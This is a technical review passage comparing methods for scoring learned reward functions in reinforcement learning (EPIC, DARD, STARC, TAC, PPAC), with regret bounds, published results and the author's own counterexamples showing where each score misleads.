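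Here $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from a distribution over states, and $A$ is a draw from a distribution over actions. If the reward includes shaping with a potential $\Phi$, its value for the transition contains $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$, which also contains $-\Phi(s)$, and adds $\gamma$ times the average reward for leaving $s'$, which contains $-\Phi(s')$. Both potentials cancel, and the last term removes the constants that remain. A reward and all its shaped versions therefore have the same canonical form.

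The second step is the distance itself,

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R,\hat R) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between $C(R)$ and $C(\hat R)$ over transitions from a chosen coverage distribution $\mathcal D$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. It takes little computation. In one simple task, a low-precision comparison of several hand-written rewards took 17 seconds.

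The distance can also reveal differences that a training run would not show. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid that lead to the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards leads it to accept a small penalty to stay away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

### A bound on regret

Regret is the true return that an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. Let $\pi^*$ be optimal for the true reward $R$ and $\hat\pi$ for the candidate $\hat R$. Gleave and colleagues prove that

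$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

The constant $K$ measures coverage. At no time may either policy make a transition with more than $K$ times its probability under $\mathcal D$.

The regret therefore goes to zero as the distance does. But at ordinary distances the bound is too loose to be very useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $16/(1-\gamma)$ is 1,600. Under uniform coverage, $K$ can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, or 9,604 for the 49 cells and four actions of Room. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether EPIC predicts the outcome of training.

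### Rewards for a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, where the agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned one reward by regression on true reward values, one from preferences between trajectories, and two with AIRL, a method that infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. They then trained policies from scratch on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The returns in the table are averages over nine runs.

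| Reward | Distance, random policy's transitions | Distance, expert's transitions | Distance, mixture | True return, training maze | True return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
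| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage (built to fool the test) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, but it is less informative about how the good ones compare. The preference reward is about twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward is, but the policy trained on it is equally good in the first maze and better in the second.

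In the first version of the paper, from June 2020, the AIRL reward on states and actions worked in the training maze, with a return of −6.91 compared with −5.99 for the true reward, but failed in the altered maze, with −28.5. Its distance of 0.55 would have been a warning to a designer who had tested it only by training. The other AIRL reward did better in the altered maze (−11.7) than in the training maze (−28.5). In the final version, the reward on states and actions fails in both mazes, so the evidence that EPIC catches failures a training run would miss is weak.

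### Low error and high regret

Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that spot, and an expert has no reason to go there. Mirage therefore looks almost perfect when compared with the true reward on either policy's transitions, although an agent trained on it does as badly as one trained on the worst AIRL reward. Only the mixture of the two policies, which gets around the wall and then wanders, reveals the difference. This is why Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

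A short calculation, which is not from the paper, shows that the problem affects any reward learned from data. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error of $\hat R$ over $\mathcal D$. If a policy makes no transition more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in $\mathcal D$, its average error per step is at most $K\varepsilon$, and its returns under the two rewards differ by at most $K\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The candidate can underrate $\pi^*$ by that much and overrate $\hat\pi$ by that much, so

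$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2K\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

A low error guarantees low regret only if the error is small compared with $1/K$. Suppose one in 10,000 transitions in the data leaves the agent where it was, and the learned reward overrates this transition by 10. The average error is only 0.001. But an agent that repeats the transition forever encounters the error at every step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ its return under the learned reward is 1,000 too high.

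Better coverage does not help if the method learns the wrong quantity. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a three-state task in which the reward that minimises the learning loss equals the optimal value function plus a constant. This holds for any distribution of comparisons between transitions that connects all the states. The optimal policy under the learned reward has an average true reward of −1, although a positive average is possible. Using optimal values as a shaping potential does not change the optimal policy, but using them as the reward encourages the agent to stay near the goal. The learning loss would not reveal this problem, but comparing the learned reward with the true reward would.

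### Impossible and missing transitions

Because EPIC draws $S'$ independently of $s$, its canonical form includes moves that cannot happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. The values of a learned reward for such moves are unreliable, since the training data contain nothing like them. Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws the next states from a model of the environment:

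$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ one that can follow $s'$. The last term may still include impossible moves from $S'$ to $S''$, but they are close to real ones. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

The table gives Wulfe and colleagues' results for two learned rewards in each of two tasks, with transitions from a random policy. Returns are comparable only within a task.

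| Task | Learned reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | Regression | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls | Preferences | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 |
| Robot arm | Regression | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Robot arm | Preferences | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

With the balls, EPIC rates both rewards as nearly unrelated to the true one, although they train good policies. With the arm, it places the worse reward slightly closer to the true one. DARD orders the rewards correctly in both tasks, but its distances for the arm differ by only about 0.01, while the return falls by more than half. These results also cover only four rewards. Wulfe and colleagues report that DARD is poorly suited to PointMaze, because neighbouring transitions there have nearly the same reward, and noise in a learned reward can dominate the comparison.

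Missing data can also distort both distances. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show this for EPIC with eight states and a constant reward plus random shaping. The canonical reward should be the same across the random shapings, and it is when the sample contains every transition. With about a third of the transitions missing, the canonical value of one transition has a standard deviation of 2.84, which rises to 7.36 with 77% missing. Their distance, SRRD, adds terms to the canonical form so that its averages rely more on transitions that the data are likely to contain. They also prove an upper bound on regret for SRRD.

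### STARC and its two bounds

The EPIC distance between two rewards can be close to 0 even when they have opposite values for every possible transition. This happens if they share huge values for impossible transitions, because those values dominate the correlation. The best policy under one reward is then the worst under the other. EPIC's regret bound still holds because it scales with $\|R\|_2$, which is also huge.

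The EPIC distance can also be positive for two rewards that rank all policies identically. If an action has several possible outcomes, a designer can move reward from one outcome to another without changing the action's expected reward. This changes the reward's canonical form but leaves every policy's expected return the same.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances without these faults. A STARC distance converts both rewards to a canonical form that removes shaping and also averages over outcomes, divides each by its size, and measures how far apart the results are. Suppose that the candidate rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Skalse and colleagues prove that switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ then loses at most

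$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\Big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\Big)\, d(R,\hat R),$$

and that for some such pair the loss is at least the same expression with a smaller constant $L$ in place of $U$. The constants depend on the environment and the chosen distance, but not on the rewards. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both bounds can differ from a STARC distance only by limited factors.

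The most practical canonical form uses the values of a fixed policy $\pi$, which can be as simple as choosing actions at random:

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb E\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big] - V^\pi(s) = A^\pi(s,a).$$

This is the advantage of $a$ under $\pi$. The distance compares the advantages that the same policy has under the two rewards.

Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for this version of STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. The choice of norm mattered as much as the canonical form, and a different norm reduced EPIC's correlation to 0.052. Because the rewards were random and regret was calculated for exactly optimal policies, the test does not show how well the distances would rank a designer's candidates after a real training run.

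In larger environments, a neural network has to estimate the values. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this can take as much computation as learning a policy, which the distance was supposed to avoid. Sampling noise can also make the estimates inaccurate. For a simulated arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, when the correct distance is 0. They estimated a distance of 1.71 between the true reward and the same reward with its sign reversed. The estimates ranked the rewards sensibly, but a designer could not use them in the regret bound.

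### Which loss the bound covers

The reward closest to the true reward may not be the best one to train on. A calculation for the corridor, which is not from the paper, shows why. The calculation uses the advantages of the coin-flipping policy and converts their correlation to a distance between 0 and 1, as EPIC does.

| Reward | Distance from the true reward | True return of its optimal policy |
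|---|---|---|
| True reward with any shaping | 0 | 0.81 |
| Bonus of 0.2 for each step from A to B | 0.21 | 0 |
| Fine of 1 for each step left in A | 0.32 | 0.81 |

The reward with the bonus is closer to the true reward, but it is the one that leads to endless shuttling.

This does not contradict the theorem, which covers every pair of policies, not just optimal ones. A policy that flips a coin in A and steps right everywhere else has a true return of 0.74. Under the reward with the fine, its return is −0.17, which is lower than the 0 for endless shuttling. Switching from this policy to shuttling would lose almost all of the true return. A STARC distance measures how badly the candidate could mislead *some* optimiser. A designer who expects training to reach the optimum would still choose the reward with the fine.

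One STARC distance can also compare the learner's next update under the candidate reward with its next update under the true reward. It weights each advantage by $d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$, where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. For a tabular softmax learner that takes every action in every state, these weighted advantages are the entries of the exact policy gradient, so the distance depends only on the angle between the two rewards' gradients. The distance is still zero when the candidate is a shaped version of the true reward.

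### Equal distance, unequal speed

In the three-state example, Devidze and colleagues' 2021 criterion gives the true reward a much lower score than the same reward shaped with the optimal values. EPIC, DARD and STARC all give a distance of 0 between the two rewards.

The distances predict the policy that good optimisation would eventually reach, but they don't measure how quickly a learner gets there, which can matter a lot for real learners. In Room, the Q-learner reached 95% of the total reward over a thousand times faster with this kind of shaping than with the true reward alone, although good optimisation would eventually reach the same policy with either reward.

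When training is limited, the difference in speed can also affect the final result. In Wulfe and colleagues' task with the balls, policies trained on the true reward got an average true return of 9.6, compared with 12.0 for the shaped version and 10.8 for the preference reward, which had a DARD distance of 0.11. Choosing the reward closest to the true one could therefore have meant choosing the true reward, which produced the worst policy. With the robot arm, shaping made no clear difference (78.4, with a standard error of 3.2, compared with 82.4).

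Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest using reward distances to find rewards that are easier to learn from than a sparse reward but have the same optimal policies. A designer can use a distance to confirm that a candidate is equivalent to the sparse reward, but not to identify which equivalent candidate is easiest to learn from. That would require a second score, such as one of Devidze's.

### Recent uses

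Several papers from 2026 use these distances to measure how accurate a reward is. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) introduces a reward-prediction benchmark and scores the predictions with EPIC, simplified to a plain correlation. The simplification is valid for rewards that depend only on the state, because their canonical form is $\gamma\big(R(s') - \mathbb E[R(S)]\big)$.

*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance between rewards from vision-language models and the true reward in every environment tested. The paper takes this as a sign that the reward itself improved and that the trained policies did not merely benefit from accidental shaping. EPIC suits this argument because it ignores shaping, but a smaller distance does not rule out that shaping also contributed to the policies' success.

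*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores a learned reward by how well its ranking of trajectories agrees with the true reward's. The paper's stated aim is aligned rewards "rather than reward functions that can train policies".

In the most direct recent test, distance was a poor predictor of how well a reward performed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines four methods that improve a reward over several rounds, and measures the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's reference reward. The methods produced better policies without bringing the rewards closer to the reference. The Spearman correlation between distance and a reward's rank by benchmark score was −0.08 across ten robot-arm tasks and +0.08 across a set of simulated robots. On single tasks it reached 0.4 in either direction.

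This is evidence against using EPIC to choose among candidates in such a search, but not against the regret bound. The 1,024 transitions came from a competent policy, and Mirage shows how much such narrow coverage can miss. Training also stopped early based on the benchmark score, so a reward could do well even if further optimisation would have ruined the policy. Policies were compared by benchmark score rather than by the reference reward, and, as with Eureka's rewards, a candidate far from the reference can still produce a policy that does the task well.

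## Scoring a reward from demonstrations when the true reward is unknown

The distances in the previous section all require the true reward, which a designer still trying to write it down does not have. But an expert may be able to demonstrate the task, or watch two attempts and pick the better one. Two recent scores use this kind of evidence. One compares rankings of trajectories (records of single attempts), and the other compares rankings of policies.

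### Agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks a set of trajectories, or just picks the better one in some pairs. The candidate reward orders the same pairs by return. TAC measures how well the two orders agree, using a standard rank correlation called Kendall's tau-b:

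$$\mathrm{TAC} = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_r)(C + D + T_h)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs ranked in the same order by the reward and the person, and $D$ is the number ranked in opposite orders. $T_r$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $T_h$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

In the paper's example, a car can drive safely (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A fourth option is a gamble that ends in safe driving 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time, so its expected return is 4. The reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, so TAC is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Lowering the crash return below −90 would make the gamble worse than parking and raise TAC to 1.

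Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping cannot change TAC if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states, but it can otherwise. In the corridor, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects 0.81 from A and 1 from C. Shaping with the optimal values as the potential changes both returns to 0. The proof also assumes an infinite horizon. If a clip stops mid-episode, the potential of its last state remains in the return.

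A person can rank only a few trajectories, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how closely scores from small sets match those from a large one. In a small grid task called Hungry-Thirsty, they scored 54 rewards with random sets of 12 trajectories and with a set of 1,200. The correlation between the scores averaged 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.11 across samples. With sets of 25, the correlation was 0.93. The sets have to be varied, because trajectories from one part of the task don't show a reward's errors elsewhere. The researchers suggest collecting trajectories from partly trained agents with different rewards.

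### TAC and the policies that training produces

Eleven practitioners then chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, with and without TAC. The correct choice was the reward that trained better agents, averaged over three learning algorithms and many settings. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and 93% of the time when they also saw TAC. They also found the task less demanding with TAC.

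This shows that TAC can identify rewards that fail completely. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward ended with an average return below 2, compared with 30 to 52 for the better reward and about 96 for an optimal policy. The "expert" ranking also came from the task's own performance measure, so it had none of the inconsistencies of human judgement.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. All participants saw the returns their weights gave the clips, and six also saw TAC. The researchers then trained policies on each participant's final reward, using five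 random seeds. The average success rate was 0.63 for the group with TAC and 0.20 for the group without it.

The paper's appendix lists TAC and the success rate for every participant's reward. Here they are in order of TAC:

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TAC** | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| **Success rate** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

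The Spearman correlation between the two rows is about 0.65. That is respectable for a score that involves no training, but eleven rewards are too few to estimate it precisely. The three rewards with the lowest TAC all failed, and the two with the highest succeeded. The score is of little use between 0.6 and 0.75, where a reward with a TAC of 0.62 produced policies that always landed on the pad and one with 0.68 produced policies that never did.

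Tuning by hand was slow, so the researchers also had a program choose the weights by maximising a smooth version of TAC. Policies trained on these rewards succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 50% for policies trained on rewards learned from preferences in the usual way and 100% for those trained on the task's default reward. The difference between 70% and 50% was within the noise.

### From demonstrations to a ladder of policies

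The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) uses pairs of trajectories to build a sequence of policies. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) assume that every preferred trajectory comes from one expert policy $\pi^E$, which is optimal for the unknown true reward, and that every rejected trajectory comes from a single worse policy. The two trajectories in a pair start in the same state.

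The first step estimates the expert's action values $Q^E(s,a)$ from the preferred trajectories, using SPOIL, a 2025 method by Moulin, Neu and Viano. SPOIL keeps a policy $\pi_t$ and looks for the values that most favour the expert's actions over those of $\pi_t$:

$$Q_t = \arg\max_Q\; \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\pi^E}\Big[Q(s,a) - \mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi_t}\big[Q(s,a')\big]\Big].$$

It then makes actions with high values more likely and repeats. By comparison, the 2024 criterion of Devidze and colleagues requires the target's advantages to come from a teacher who can already solve the task.

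The second step trains a policy $\pi_1$ to imitate the rejected trajectories. This policy is the bottom rung of the ladder.

The third step moves it towards the expert. For a policy $\pi_k$, define the surrogate advantage

$$\hat A_k(s,a) = Q^E(s,a) - \sum_b \pi_k(b \mid s)\,Q^E(s,b),$$

which compares an action with the policy's average action, assuming that the expert takes over afterwards. The next policy is

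$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\exp\big(\hat A_k(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

A higher temperature $\alpha$ makes the update smaller. For a neural network, Wang and colleagues approximate the update by imitating the policy's own actions, with more weight on those with a high surrogate advantage. They repeat the update until the policy matches the expert, and keep $K$ policies spaced roughly evenly in estimated value.

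Finally, the method runs all $K$ policies from the starting state of each pair and ranks them by their total reward under the candidate. PPAC is the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order of the ladder, averaged over the starting states.

The method updates policies only to build the ladder, and it never uses the candidate reward to update them. A designer with 16 candidates can record the $K$ policies' trajectories once and then recompute only the returns for each candidate. Recording the trajectories requires a simulator or access to the real environment.

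### Does every update improve the policy?

The order of policies in the ladder is used in place of the true reward, so each policy must be better than the one before. Wang and colleagues say that an exact update raises the true value of every state, and that repeated updates from any initial policy produce a strictly improving sequence.

The following calculation, which is not from the paper, tests this claim. In the first of two states, "safe" gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, while "risky" gives no reward and leads to the second state. In the second state, "good" gives a reward of 10 and "bad" gives −100. Either action ends the episode. Without discounting, the expert chooses risky and then good. The learner chooses risky with probability 0.5 and good with probability 0.001. The table shows exact updates at a temperature of 100. The surrogate value is the expected return in the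 first state if the expert takes over after one action.

| Updates | Probability of risky | Probability of good | Surrogate value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 7.50 | −47.4 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.003 | 7.56 | −48.6 |
| 3 | 0.537 | 0.026 | 7.69 | −49.9 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.197 | 7.81 | −41.9 |
| 10 | 0.622 | 0.984 | 8.11 | 7.0 |

The first three updates make the policy worse. The expert would earn 10 after choosing risky, so these updates make risky more likely. But the learner itself has to act in the second state, where it almost always chooses bad.

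The published argument relies on a lemma about the surrogate value, which rises with every update even though the true value might not. The shortcut across the narrow bridge caused the same problem for the 2024 criterion. The surrogate value averaged over the states that the expert visits equals that criterion's performance measure $M$, up to a constant.

The main text sets no condition on the temperature or the initial policy that would rule out this example, so the guarantee as stated there cannot hold in general. The proofs are in a separate supplement, which might add an assumption that excludes the example, but the guarantee would then be narrower.

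The dip may do little harm in practice. A single update at a temperature of 10 does as much as ten updates at 100 and skips the dip. Keeping policies at even intervals of surrogate value also helps. With five rungs spaced by the surrogate value in the first state, the second rung would be the policy after about ten updates, which is far better than the first.

### What demonstrations leave open

The table uses the exact action values of the expert, but demonstrations alone do not determine them. If $Q^E$ and the transition probabilities were known, the true reward would follow directly:

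$$R(s,a) = Q^E(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[V^E(s')\big].$$

So a method that could recover $Q^E$ exactly could also recover the reward in any environment a designer can simulate. Wang and colleagues call recovering the exact reward from demonstrations an open, ill-posed problem.

In the two-state task, the expert always chooses risky and then good. The demonstrations would look the same if the reward for bad were −1 or the reward for safe were 9. They show which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. SPOIL therefore finds one set of values that fits the expert's behaviour. A ladder built from these values can still lead to the expert, but the order in which the policy corrects its mistakes depends partly on guesses. If it corrects a minor mistake first and makes a serious one more likely, a middle rung can be worse than the one below it.

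### Five rewards in two tasks

Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on two tasks with known true rewards. In DoorKey, an agent in a grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. In both tasks, the expert was a fully trained policy and the worse policy was an earlier checkpoint from the same run. They used ten versions of DoorKey, with five trajectories from each policy and five rungs. For HalfCheetah, they used 50 trajectories from each policy and 20 rungs.

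The researchers built five rewards, which they ranked from best to worst. The first is the true reward, and the second is a shaped version of it. The third adds a small bonus for an unrelated second goal, and the fourth adds a large one. The fifth is a constant reward in DoorKey and a random one in HalfCheetah. The table also includes STARC distances from the true reward, where lower is better.

| Reward | STARC, DoorKey | TAC, DoorKey | PPAC, DoorKey | STARC, HalfCheetah | TAC, HalfCheetah | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
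|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shaped | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small second goal | 1.66 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large second goal | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | 1.60 | −1.00 | −0.94 | 1.89 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC is the only one of the three that reproduces the intended order in both tasks, with equal scores for the true and the shaped reward. The true reward's scores also provide a check on the ladder's order. With five rungs, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation by 0.1, so the average of 0.98 in DoorKey is equivalent to one such swap in every five rankings. The ladder was therefore nearly in the right order in that task, whether or not the proof holds.

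The comparison is a less fair test of the other two scores. The correct STARC distance for the shaped reward is 0, so the 1.32 and 0.67 come from estimation errors rather than a flaw in the definition, as with the simulated arm.

TAC had only trajectories from a good policy and a mediocre one. Any reward that favours the good policy's trajectories over the mediocre one's gets a perfect score, even if it misjudges all the trajectories of intermediate quality. PPAC can test the reward on those because it generates new trajectories from intermediate policies. Giving TAC the same trajectories would show whether PPAC's advantage comes from its formula or from the extra data.

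The constant reward carries no information, so it should score around 0, but it scores −0.94. This is probably because better policies reach the goal in fewer steps and so collect a positive constant fewer times. A constant of −1 per step would reverse the ranking and score about +0.94. The paper claims that adding a constant to a reward does not affect PPAC, but this is true only if all episodes have the same length.

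Most importantly, Wang and colleagues don't report training policies on the five rewards, so the assumed order is untested. A small bonus for a second goal might not change the optimal policy at all, or it might trap the agent in a loop. A variant of PPAC that uses checkpoints from a different imitation method as rungs gives the HalfCheetah reward with the small bonus a score of 0.98, the same as the true reward. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure of the variant, but if the bonus is harmless, the variant's score is right and PPAC's score of 0.75 is too low.

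Even a perfect score can be misleading. One example is the corridor with a bonus of 0.2 for each step from A to B, scored on a ladder of policies that runs from coin-flipping to always stepping right and is built with the exact action values. The return with the bonus rises steadily along the ladder, from 0.77 to 1.01, so this reward has a PPAC of 1, although its optimal policy shuttles between A and B forever. No policy on the ladder does this, so ranking them cannot reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high PPAC supports a reward only for behaviour the trajectories cover.

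### Ranking trajectories instead of training policies

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses TAC for its main results and gives reasons for that choice. The paper's method, EARS, is for situations where trying out policies is dangerous or slow. Two language models, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, agree on a few measurable features, such as the share of a population that is critically ill. EARS then creates made-up trajectories by choosing a total for each feature, collects judgments about which of two trajectories is better, and fits weights to those judgments.

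The tests cover pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. To compute TAC, the researchers took 500 trajectories from checkpoints of a policy in training on the true reward. For one of the insulin rewards, a language model that received a detailed description and wrote the reward directly achieved a TAC of 0.21. EARS, with a language model answering the comparisons from the same description, achieved 0.84. (In other experiments the true reward supplied the answers, through a model fitted to its ranking of the same 500 trajectories. This makes those results look somewhat better than they should.)

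The use of a surrogate is defended partly on the grounds that training takes too much computation. An insulin episode lasts 5,760 steps, and finding an optimal policy for any of the tasks is out of reach. That is a good reason to use a surrogate, but it isn't evidence that the surrogate is accurate. The researchers did train policies on the true rewards to collect their trajectories. Training on a few of the learned rewards as well would have shown whether a higher TAC goes with better policies in these tasks.

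The paper also argues that TAC evaluates a reward more fully because it tests how the reward ranks all trajectories, not just the ones at the top. This is an advantage when the trained policies happen to behave well despite a flawed reward. But training pushes a policy towards the trajectories with the highest return, so errors at the top of the ranking do the most harm, and TAC gives them no extra weight. Suppose a candidate ranks 500 trajectories perfectly, except that it places the worst one first. That makes 499 of the 124,750 pairs wrong, so TAC is still 0.992, even though a learner that can reproduce the worst trajectory will do so in every episode.

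The paper says that the set of trajectories must be large and diverse, but checkpoints from training on the true reward are unlikely to include the behaviour that a flawed reward would encourage. The Mirage reward in PointMaze depended on the same gap in coverage. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using trajectories from agents trained on several different rewards, which would be more likely to expose such errors.

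The paper offers EARS as a way to specify rewards for reinforcement learning agents. For that use, the most important trajectories are the ones that training on the learned reward would produce, and the 500 in the test set include none of them. The remaining argument for this test set is that the paper aims for a reward that expresses what people want, whether or not it can train a policy. That is reasonable for a reward that will only compare finished policies, because no learning algorithm will exploit its errors.
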